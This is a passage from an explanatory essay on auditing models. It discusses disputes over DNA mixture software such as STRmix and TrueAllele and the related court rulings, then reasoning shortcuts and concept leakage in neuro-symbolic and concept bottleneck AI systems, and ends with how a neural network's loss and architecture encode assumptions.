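| Part | What the programmer or analyst has to specify |
|---|---|
| Number of contributors | How many people left DNA, which the analyst usually decides before the run |
| Peak heights | How tall each peak should be, given the amount and condition of each person's DNA |
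| Missing peaks ("drop-out") | How often the laboratory fails to detect an allele that is present |
| Spurious peaks | How often contamination adds a peak ("drop-in") or copying errors produce one ("stutter") |
| Population frequencies | How common each allele is among the people who might have left the DNA instead |

These parts interact. According to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*, an August 2025 overview, a stutter peak is usually one repeat shorter than the true allele and 10 to 15 percent as high. A small peak in that position could therefore be stutter or come from a person who left very little DNA.

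An invented example with one locus and one contributor shows how much a single assumption can matter. The suspect has alleles 11 and 14, but the laboratory detects only an 11. In the population, 10 percent of alleles are 11s. If the suspect left the DNA, the 14 must have dropped out. If someone else did, that person could have two 11s, or an 11 and another allele that dropped out. Let d be the probability that any one allele drops out. Ignoring peak heights and spurious peaks, the likelihood ratio simplifies to

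LR = d / (0.01 + 0.19d)

| Probability of drop-out | Likelihood ratio | Evidence that the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | contributed |
| 10% | 3.4 | contributed |
| 1% | 0.84 | did not contribute (very weak) |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | did not contribute |

The same peak counts for or against the suspect depending on whether d is above or below about 1.2 percent. The programs treat the loci as independent and multiply their ratios, so small differences compound. If two programs differ by a factor of 1.7 at each of 21 loci, their final answers differ by a factor of about 70,000.

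### Two answers for one plastic bag

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal drug case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same DNA mixture. Both programs' results supported the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the mixture. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave ratios from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

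The difference could still matter a great deal to a court. If the other evidence made it ten times more likely than not that the defendant's DNA was on the bag, the probability would be 29 percent after the STRmix result and less than 0.001 percent after the weakest TrueAllele result.

Thompson compared the programs' results locus by locus and traced their disagreement to differences in modelling parameters and methods, in the thresholds for discarding small peaks, and in the estimated shares of DNA from each contributor. Thompson also found that TrueAllele uses what the paper calls an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci. The choice of reference population alone changed TrueAllele's answer by a factor of 14.

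Everyone in the argument that followed had some stake in it. Thompson had consulted for the prosecution, as Thompson's *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) explains, and the prosecution wanted to keep the DNA evidence out. The main replies came from people connected with the two programs. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) replied for STRmix in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, and Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied with two co-authors.

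Both replies emphasise the threshold. Laboratories measure peak height in relative fluorescence units (rfu) and discard peaks below a set height, because very small peaks may be noise. The laboratory that ran STRmix used a threshold of 40 rfu, so the program received 24 peaks. TrueAllele models the noise instead and received 210. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in a commentary on Thompson's article, report rerunning STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues ran it at 25 rfu, though with generic settings they would not use for real casework.

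| Program and threshold | Source of the result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu (11 peaks) | Perlin, Butt and Wilson | 1 in 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu (24 peaks) | Original case report | 1 in 24 |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | Kalafut and colleagues | 1 in 125,000 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu (38 peaks) | Perlin, Butt and Wilson | 1 in 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu (54 peaks) | Perlin, Butt and Wilson | 1 in 4.8 million |
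| TrueAllele (210 peaks) | Original case report | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 16.7 million |

The threshold clearly explains most of the gap. But Perlin, Butt and Wilson also conclude that more data yielded more information, which does not quite fit their own results. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the exclusion about six times weaker. The extra peaks may have been noise, or some may have matched the defendant. When Kalafut and colleagues lowered the threshold from 40 to 25 rfu, they gained 11 peaks, of which four were consistent with the defendant and seven were not.

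The threshold determines what data the model receives before STRmix calculates anything, as do the formulas that turn the Khepera's sensor readings into Dir and Prox before its model runs. An auditor who checked only the model's equations could therefore miss the assumption with the largest effect.

### Two contributors or three

The assumed number of contributors mattered almost as much. At 40 rfu, only one locus showed three peaks. One person has at most two alleles per locus, so that locus implied at least two people. The analyst assumed exactly two, and Thompson recommended repeating the analysis with three. Kalafut and colleagues did so at 25 rfu, and the ratio went from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 20. They consider a third contributor unlikely because they found no sign of one even among peaks as low as 10 rfu, but acknowledge they cannot rule one out.

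One published method for handling this uncertainty averages the two ratios. If w is the probability of three contributors, given the peaks and assuming that the defendant was not among them, then

LR = 0.000008 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w

If w, the chance of an unseen third person, is 1 percent, the ratio is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the exclusion about 60 times weaker. STRmix's own function for an uncertain number of contributors returned 1 in 17,000, which would correspond to a w of about 0.1 percent in the formula above. Kalafut and colleagues describe 1 in 17,000 as close to the two-person answer, but it is more than seven times weaker.

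### Locating a disagreement without settling it

The developers also dispute parts of Thompson's comparison. For each possible genotype, STRmix provides a weight based on P(peaks | genotype), while TrueAllele provides P(genotype | peaks). In both replies, the developers object that Thompson compared these different quantities directly. Perlin, Butt and Wilson add that Thompson discussed two genotypes as if TrueAllele had given them zero probability, when it had given 0.00022 and 0.00018. They defend the supposedly ad hoc procedure by citing a validation study of missing alleles. An auditor with TrueAllele's full output could check the two probabilities, but would need test data to decide whether the procedure is sound.

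After the calculation, the analyst chose to report the figure STRmix gives its users, which is the lower end of a range of plausible ratios. This is the figure in the range most favourable to the suspect, so it is cautious when the ratio is above 1 and the evidence points towards the suspect. Here the ratio was below 1, and Thompson objected that reporting the lower end overstated the case for exclusion. Kalafut and colleagues mention 0.11, or about 1 in 9, as another ratio from the case, so this choice may have changed the answer by a factor of nearly three. They would prefer laboratories to report the best single estimate.

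None of this shows which answer is right. When STRmix came close to TrueAllele at 10 rfu, both programs were using very small peaks, and they could have agreed because the same noise misled them. Kalafut and colleagues compare the situation to two conflicting weather forecasts, which are of little help until someone checks each forecaster's record. Thompson likewise accepts that only tests on DNA from known people can show whether a lower threshold makes the program more accurate.

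They disagree about what to do in an actual case. Thompson wants analysts to try several thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues answer that a laboratory should fix its settings in advance, because an analyst with several results may pick the most convenient one. That danger is much smaller if an auditor reports all the results. A court that saw only the ratio of 24 would not know how much it depended on the threshold.

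The judge held a hearing on the DNA evidence but never ruled on it. According to Perlin, Butt and Wilson, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of that evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

The programs have also given very different results on other samples. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a study by Greenspoon and colleagues that compared STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mock casework mixtures. Of 152 pairs of ratios, 52 percent agreed to within a factor of 100, and 26 percent differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Greenspoon and colleagues considered only 9 percent of the differences informative, because many of the ratios were between 1/1,000 and 1,000, a range they treated as inconclusive. By that standard, the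 STRmix result for the plastic bag was inconclusive and the TrueAllele result was a strong exclusion.

For one four-person mixture, STRmix strongly supported the presence of a person whom TrueAllele strongly excluded, and their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. Greenspoon and colleagues attributed this mainly to how the programs handle missing alleles and stutter. Both are explicit parts of the models, so the researchers could locate the source of the disagreement.

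### Different answers from the same program

STRmix can also give different results for the same input, because it explores the possible genotypes by a random walk that differs from run to run. Butler and colleagues describe a study in which three laboratories ran STRmix on 265 DNA profiles with identical input files and settings. More than 92 percent of the ratios agreed to within a factor of 10. The researchers ran the remaining profiles ten more times in one laboratory and found five main reasons for their poor precision.

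A factor of 10 matters a lot for a ratio of 24 but hardly at all for a ratio of a billion. An earlier study that Butler and colleagues cite ran four versions of another program, CEESIt, five times on each of 101 profiles. The results varied more when a profile had more contributors or less DNA. Kalafut and colleagues say that STRmix has low precision for ratios below 1. Chance may therefore explain some of the differences between the reruns in the table above, but it is unlikely to explain the factor of 50,000 between the two original reports.

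### What the code reviews found

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which laboratories used from 2010. Nathan Adams, an expert for the defence in a federal case, was the first outsider to review its source code. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* recounts that Adams found a function that discards data under certain circumstances. The laboratory had not mentioned the function in testimony, at conferences or in its peer-reviewed papers, and it contradicted the method they described. In late 2017, a federal judge unsealed the code at the request of the defence and the news organisation ProPublica. The discovery of the function raised questions about evidence in more than a thousand cases.

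Checking the published equations could not have revealed this function, because it was only in the code. Tests on known samples might have missed it too, because a program that discards some data can still distinguish contributors from non-contributors most of the time. Good test results would therefore not have shown that the laboratory's description was false. The medical examiner's office has also validated STRmix for its own laboratory.

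The history of errors in STRmix supports code review less strongly. In 2015, a newspaper in Queensland, Australia, reported a coding error that affected 60 criminal cases and led to new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. Several organisations later cited the error in American litigation as a reason to open such software to inspection. *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (STRmix, 2021) disputes their account. It says that laboratory analysts noticed the fault while using the program, and that the changes were minor and were made before any of the 24 cases reached court. Some of the new statements gave the same ratio as before, because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the error in 22.

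STRmix also says that outside experts had inspected its code three times without finding an error that affected performance, although some errors were present at the time. By its count, 14 coding errors were found after release. Users or developers noticed three through unusual results and found the other 11 by recalculating intermediate results separately. STRmix has an obvious interest in this account, but its admission that reviewers missed real errors is evidence against relying on code review alone. The 11 errors found by recalculation show one advantage of an explicit model, since anyone who knows the equations and has the intermediate numbers can check a step without reading the code.

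Comparing programs can also expose errors, although Kalafut and colleagues are frustrated with such comparisons. Butler and colleagues mention a 2021 comparison of STRmix with EuroForMix that revealed a coding error in how EuroForMix treated stutter, but could not show which program was more accurate overall.

### State v. Pickett

A leading American ruling concerned TrueAllele's source code. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, prosecutors used TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett with a revolver and a ski mask. Perlin testified for two days that the software was reliable. The defence then asked for the source code so that its expert could prepare for cross-examination, but the trial judge refused.

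In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can inspect the code of novel DNA software, along with its design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's trade secrets, and anything else relevant to the case. The court addressed secrecy with a protective order, which lets the defence expert study the code but not disclose it.

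Cybergenetics had described TrueAllele's mathematics in journal articles, but the court distinguished a sound method from software that correctly carries it out. In 2016, a panel of presidential science advisers said that independent experts should check both, and the court found that none had checked whether TrueAllele's software correctly carried out its method. The company had offered to let the defence expert read the code on a device at the prosecutor's office and take notes but not copy it. According to Criminal Legal News, the court considered those terms an undue burden.

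Part of the ruling's supporting evidence is contested. The court wrote that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after its developers had to reveal the code in 2015. Thirteen days after the ruling, the developers published a rebuttal saying that no code review had found any of STRmix's errors. The court's other main example, the Forensic Statistical Tool, is much stronger because the reviewer found a function that contradicted the published method.

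Prosecutors asked the Supreme Court of New Jersey to overturn the ruling, arguing that the appeals court had disregarded many validation studies. In August 2025, Criminal Legal News still cited the decision as apparently the first by an American appeals court to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. New Jersey has since changed the test for scientific evidence that the court applied in *Pickett*, which was whether scientists generally accepted a method. In a later challenge to STRmix, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office argued in its *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* brief that the evidence was reliable under a 2023 state ruling and the federal *Daubert* decision. Under *Daubert*, a judge assesses whether the reasoning and methods are scientifically valid, and general acceptance is only one consideration.

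Defence teams can inspect STRmix's code without a court ruling if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. But confidentiality limits how much others can learn from an inspection. In a Washington State case, Adams testified that STRmix's code contained important information available nowhere else, but a protective order barred Adams from revealing exactly what the code contained. An expert in a later case might therefore have to repeat the work.

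### Whether testing can replace reading the code

Developers argue that validation studies are a better guide to a program's accuracy than its source code. In these studies, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people, runs the software and sees how often it identifies the right ones. This tests the equations, the code and the laboratory's settings together, whereas someone could read and approve every line of code without learning how accurate the program is. Perlin, Butt and Wilson cite eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, covering mixtures of 2 to 10 people.

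These tests can show whether a program tends to point in the right direction, but they can't easily confirm an extreme ratio. Butler and colleagues stress that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio to compare the answer with. An indirect check is to see how often the program assigns true contributors a ratio of 1 in 1,000 or lower. If the program's probabilities are correct, the chance of this for a true contributor is at most 1 in 1,000, because each such result is at least 1,000 times less probable when the person contributed than when they did not, and the total probability of these results for a non-contributor cannot exceed 1.

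The three-laboratory STRmix study produced 913 ratios for known contributors in each laboratory. On average, at most 38 of these should be as low as 1 in 24, which researchers can check. The expected number as low as 1 in 1.2 million is less than 0.001, so even if a program produced such false exclusions a hundred times too often, 913 tests would probably not include one. Perlin, Butt and Wilson give TrueAllele's false-negative rate for the plastic bag as 1 in 222 million, which is too low for any laboratory to measure on known samples. TrueAllele calculates this rate from its own distribution of likelihood ratios, so the rate depends on the model that an auditor would be trying to check.

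Outsiders also need the test data. Butler and colleagues found that the public validation data are not detailed enough for an independent assessment. Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their data privately, but the team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. The team encourages two forensic standards bodies to set minimum requirements for validation data and to recommend publishing them. It advises anyone assessing a particular case to look at tests on samples of similar complexity.

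A federal court in California applied that principle in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024). Police had found a gun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz, and an analyst judged that the gun had five people's DNA on it. STRmix returned a likelihood ratio of 540 million in favour of Ortiz having contributed. The software's validation covered mixtures of up to five people, but as Criminal Legal News reports, a defence expert showed good reason to think that at least six had contributed. The court excluded the result. The expert could argue this without the source code because the number of contributors was an assumption the analyst had entered by hand.

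## Auditing an explicit model that contains neural networks

In DNA software, an instrument measures the peak heights and an analyst enters the number of contributors, so an auditor can trace each input to its origin. Many other systems have to start from images or text. A self-driving car, for example, has to detect pedestrians ahead, but its camera supplies only pixels. Nobody can write a formula for this step like the one the roboticists used to calculate Dir and Prox from six sensor readings. A neural network can learn the step from examples, and an explicit model can then apply the traffic rules, which developers can write down and would not want to leave to a network. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic systems.

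Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview they updated in August 2026, describe several designs. The closest to a Bayesian program is a family that includes the programming language DeepProbLog. Its neural component gives a probability to every combination of values of the declared variables, which this literature calls concepts. The explicit part then sums over the combinations:

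P(action | image) = Σ P(action | concepts) × P(concepts | image)

This is the question formula with the concepts as the unknown variables. Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the program treats the two as independent given the image, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the car stops with probability 0.92.

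An auditor can check the rule, the independence assumption and the arithmetic, but can't trace the 0.9 any further because it comes from a network's weights. Naming the output "red light" does not ensure that it responds to red lights. Developers often train the whole system on correct actions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training then adjusts the network until the actions are right, whether or not its outputs match their names.

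### Detectors that are always wrong

Suppose a system receives two pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and must compute the exclusive or (XOR) of the digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The developer trains the system on correct XOR values without labeling the individual digits. The system's digit detector learns to report 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1.

| True digits | Correct answer | Digits reported | Answer computed from the report |
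|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every report is wrong and every answer is right. With a and b for the true digits,

(1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b

because two values differ exactly when their opposites differ. A correct detector and an inverted one give the training answers the same probability, so more answers of this kind can never favour the correct one. The lamp's brightness and the sensor's gain had the same problem, but here the undetermined quantity has a name that readers will take literally.

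A single network that takes both pictures as input can go wrong in more ways. It could map each of the four combinations of digits to any of the four, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. Its answers will be right as long as it outputs matching digits for matching pairs and different digits for different pairs. That leaves two options for each combination, or 2⁴ = 16 mappings, 15 of which misidentify digits. If the same detector is applied to each picture separately, the only wrong mapping left is the inversion.

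If a system sees three pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and must say whether the number of 1s is odd, swapping 0 and 1 in all three changes an odd count to an even one and vice versa. A, detector shared by all three positions therefore has to learn the digits correctly for the system to answer correctly. If each position had its own detector, any two of them could swap 0 and 1 and the system would still answer correctly. An auditor therefore needs to know which parts of the system share a network, as well as the rule.

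Ideally, a network shown a 1 and a 0 would express its uncertainty by giving probability 0.5 to "1, 0" and 0.5 to "0, 1". It cannot do this if the program treats the digits as independent given the pictures. If each digit had a 0.5 probability of being a 1, the program would also put 0.25 on "1, 1" and 0.25 on "0, 0", leaving the correct answer with a probability of only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards confident outputs, whether right or inverted, so an auditor cannot treat that confidence as evidence of what the outputs mean.

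### How often this happens

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system reaches correct answers through concepts that have the wrong meaning. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts can occur in many designs, whenever the rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right answer. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often they occur. They trained DeepProbLog and two systems that use the rules as a penalty during training, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the data almost perfectly. The training data covered every combination of concepts.

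| Share of runs with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each bit or digit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate processing was enough here because the data were complete. In a harder test, the researchers trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The even digits appeared in just four sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the detector reads a 6 as some digit t, these sums force it to read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as 2 + t and 2 as 8 − t. All of these are valid digits when t is anything from 1 to 6. With t = 1, the detector reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and every sum is still correct. The odd digits also have six consistent readings, so 36 mappings fit the data and 35 of them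 are wrong. (The paper counts seven readings on each side, but its equations allow six.)

The systems did learn wrong ones. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100, were between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

The paper also reports a test of DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam frames with 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person", and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the low concept score, since a network trained directly on concept labels reached just 60.3.

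Wrong concepts do most harm when someone reuses them. Marconato and colleagues imagine a car whose network labels pedestrians as red lights. The car stops for both, so testing its actions doesn't reveal the mistake. If a developer puts the same network in an ambulance, with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. They acknowledge in their overview that it is hard to judge how common such shortcuts are outside benchmarks.

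### What it costs to get the concepts right

Four things determine which shortcuts are possible: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network. A developer can change any of them. The table shows F1 scores for the concepts in DeepProbLog, with and without remedies.

| Task and remedy | Extra information needed | Without remedy | With remedy |
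|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits 0 to 3: also learn products | The product of each pair | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Even and odd sums: label two digits | Labels for the 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus a penalty for using few concept values | Labels for the 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Even and odd sums: prototypes | One labelled image per digit | 4 | 96 |
| Driving: label the concepts | 21 labels on each of about 16,000 frames | 39.4 | 60.5 |
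| Driving: prototypes | 21 labels on each of 126 frames | 8 | 16 |

In theory, labelling the 4s and 9s should be enough to rule out shortcuts. If the detector reads 4 correctly, then 10 − t = 4, so t = 6 and all the other even digits follow. In practice, the labels alone did not help DeepProbLog. The theory describes systems that fit both the labels and the sums perfectly, and a real training run may not produce one. An auditor should therefore test the trained network even when there is a proof that shortcuts are impossible.

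The prototype results come from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025). The network turns each image into a point in a space of many dimensions. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype, and the probability that a new image shows the concept depends on how close its point is to the prototype. The network then has to satisfy the rules while keeping images near the examples they resemble. With ten labelled digits, this worked far better than first training an ordinary network on the same ten images and altered copies of them, which reached 55.

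The evidence for prototypes is much weaker on driving. The score rose only from 8 without prototypes to 16 with them, and it varied by about 15 points between runs. The untreated system had scored 39.4 in the earlier study, so the two driving rows are not directly comparable. Prototypes also need a labelled image of every concept. On a task with coloured shapes, the score fell from 94 to 42 when two concepts had none.

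Improving the concepts can also reduce accuracy. In the driving experiment, labelling the concepts lowered the score for the actions from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who cares only about the current action score would therefore have a reason to keep the shortcut.

Asking a large pretrained model to label the concepts would be cheaper. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models got some basic visual concepts wrong. Models have improved since then, but an auditor would still have to measure the error rate of whichever model supplied the labels.

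An auditor can run some checks before any training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, given its rules and the combinations in its data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a method that searches exhaustively for a wrong mapping that satisfies every constraint, and suggests extra constraints to remove any it finds. In one of the paper's examples, checking only pairwise swaps would miss a shortcut, because swapping any two concept values produces a visible error but rotating several of them at once does not.

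The design of the system also matters. With labels for the 4s and 9s and the extra penalty, Logic Tensor Networks reached a concept score of 98.6, but Semantic Loss reached only 41.5, probably because Semantic Loss predicts the sums with a separate neural layer. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also find that how developers connect the rules to the network is critical.

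### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first and then uses them to predict the final answer, but it learns the second step from data and is usually trained with labels for the concepts. These labels make an inverted detector unlikely, but they do not prevent leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

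Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a value of 0.91 when someone is standing on the pavement and 0.99 when someone is crossing the road. Both values correctly count as "yes". If the second step learns to brake only above 0.95, it is using a distinction between standing and crossing that has no declared variable. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of "pedestrian" would find nothing wrong. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accurate concepts do not guarantee an effective bottleneck.

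*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the final answer, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the network's exact value for it, and H is the remaining uncertainty. If half of all frames with a pedestrian require braking, knowing only "yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to brake. If the exact value determines whether to brake, the uncertainty falls to zero and the leakage in those frames is one bit.

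*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of bottleneck model in an experiment, using two scores for leakage. The first measures how much more information a predicted concept contains about the answer than the concept's true value does. The second measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. Both scores are zero when there is no leakage.

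| Model | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks best because its concepts leak almost nothing, but this is only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. For an auditor, that is worse than leakage. The researchers used a single random seed, so the small gap between the second and third models may be due to chance. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also found that the stability of its leakage estimates depended on which classifier was used to make them.

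A test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) should catch both problems. The experimenters shuffle the concept labels among the training images, which keeps the label frequencies the same but means the labels no longer describe the images, and then retrain the model. If the model's answers depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes and 1 percent with a hundred. An existing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second step uses class information contained in continuous concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. An auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, but no new labels.

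One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second step, as in the "hard" bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding would erase the difference between 0.91 and 0.99, so the car could no longer distinguish a person standing from a person crossing and might become less safe.

For this reason, some researchers defend leakage. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts does not fully describe the task, and cites an argument that it can be harmless if people can still correct the concepts and get better answers. That may be enough for a user who wants accuracy, but an auditor who finds leakage should ask which variable is missing. In the example, the developer could declare "pedestrian crossing" so that an auditor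 can inspect the distinction.

### The proposal for readable checkpoints

A bottleneck gives an auditor one place to look, and Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that large language models need several bottlenecks. Yang calls a model's architecture generatively interpretable if the model must pass through intermediate checkpoints as it computes an output, people can understand those checkpoints without extra tools, and changing a checkpoint's value changes the later computation. In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request, and a person can inspect and change the refund amount before the system acts on it.

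Yang presents this as the minimum an audit requires. Methods that interpret a trained network from outside explain an output only after the model has produced it, which is too late if the output is an irreversible action. A model's written reasoning is also output, and does not reliably reflect the computation behind it. A single checkpoint shows only one stage of a long computation, so an auditor could not tell which step caused an error.

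Yang also argues against demanding that every part be readable. Language models represent far more concepts than their internal spaces have dimensions, by assigning them to directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every concept needed its own dimension, the number of concepts could grow only linearly, and the model would lose much of its capacity. If only the checkpoints have to be readable, the network can represent knowledge in any form between them.

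This position paper has no experiments, and Yang admits three difficulties. Nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, although the Cyc project began trying in the 1980s. Existing combinations of networks and symbols mostly follow fixed templates for one task. Which knowledge belongs in which part is also unclear, since exact rules suit symbols but judgements of similarity, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, suit networks.

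Reasoning shortcuts are a further difficulty, which Yang does not discuss. The inverted digit detector has a readable output, and changing that output changes the answer, but the output is always wrong. More checkpoints would help an auditor locate an error, but someone would also have to test whether each one represents what its name implies.

### What an auditor can still test

The most direct test is to compare the network's outputs with labelled concept values. Ten labelled digits would be enough to expose the inverted detector. To find out whether a network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the auditor needs frames that show one without the other, because in a frame with both, the auditor can't tell which one the network detected. Measuring a low error rate takes more labels. If the network detects the pedestrian in all of 300 frames that contain one, the auditor can conclude with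 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of pedestrians under those conditions. Doing this for 21 concepts, by day and by night, would take 12,600 labels for missed detections alone, compared with about 336,000 in the driving system's training set.

If there are no labels, the auditor can train the system several times from different starting points and compare the concepts the networks learn. Where the networks disagree, at least one has learned the wrong meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the meanings are right, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

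The auditor can also intervene on a declared variable. Setting "pedestrian" to "no" in a frame with no other reason to stop should make the car go. If it still stops, the action depends on something outside the declared concepts. This tests only the steps after the variable, so a system with an inverted detector would pass. To test the steps before it, the auditor can edit the pedestrian out of the image and see whether "pedestrian" changes and "red light" stays the same.

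Finally, the auditor can treat the network as an imperfect sensor and put its measured error rates into the explicit model. Suppose 2 percent of frames contain a pedestrian, and the network detects 95 percent of these but also wrongly reports a pedestrian in 1 percent of the other frames. By the same calculation as for the medical test, the probability that a reported pedestrian is there is 0.66, even if the network's own output is 0.99. The explicit model should use 0.66, and the auditor can recompute this probability for a city with more pedestrians.

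These rates have to come from tests of the concepts, because the accuracy of the final answers does not determine them. If each digit is read correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, the XOR answer is right with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This probability is the same if each digit is read correctly only 5 percent of the time.

The auditor must also check whether the network's errors are independent. When a frame contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the car fails to stop only if the network misses both. If the network misses each 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it misses both in 0.25 percent of such frames. If the misses all come from fog that hides both, it misses both in 5 percent of them, which is twenty times as often.

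## Trying the same checks on a neural network

When the whole system is a neural network, an auditor has no specification to start from. But before training, the developer chose the inputs and outputs, the loss (the score that training is meant to lower) and the architecture (which units feed which), and wrote these choices into the training code. Each choice contains assumptions, and an auditor can test some of them in the same way as those of a Bayesian program.

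### What a network declares

Choosing a loss usually amounts to choosing a distribution shape. Suppose a network computes a rotation speed f(x) from sensor readings x, and training lowers the squared difference between f(x) and the teacher's speed y. For a Gaussian centred on f(x) with a fixed standard deviation σ,

−log P(y | x) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + constant

so a lower squared error means that this Gaussian gives the recorded speeds a higher probability. The developer has in effect declared one preferred speed per situation, with the same spread in all of them. Like the Gaussian in the robot program, this network would average a teacher's left and right turns around an obstacle and drive straight at it.

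Other losses correspond to other distributions. Absolute error corresponds to one with a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct option, allows any probabilities for a fixed list of options. A penalty on the squares of the weights acts like a zero-centred Gaussian prior on each weight. An auditor with the training code can find the loss and any such penalty in a few lines.

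The architecture can contain assumptions too. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A language model's architecture rules out much less. It gives a text the probability

P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a word or part of a word. This is the full chain rule, with no conditions deleted until the text outgrows the model's input limit. A bigram model, an old kind of language model, makes each word depend only on the one before it. For a text of 1,000 words it deletes 498,501 conditions, and almost any book would refute them. An auditor who made the same comparison for a modern language model would have an empty list. The assumptions about language are in the function that computes each factor, and training sets that function's billions of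 weights.

| Check on a Bayesian program | Equivalent for a neural network |
|---|---|
| List the variables and look for missing ones | The same for inputs and outputs, but hidden units have no declared meaning |
| List the deleted conditions and test them | Often nothing to list |
| Check the distribution shapes | Read the loss, then compare the outputs with new data |
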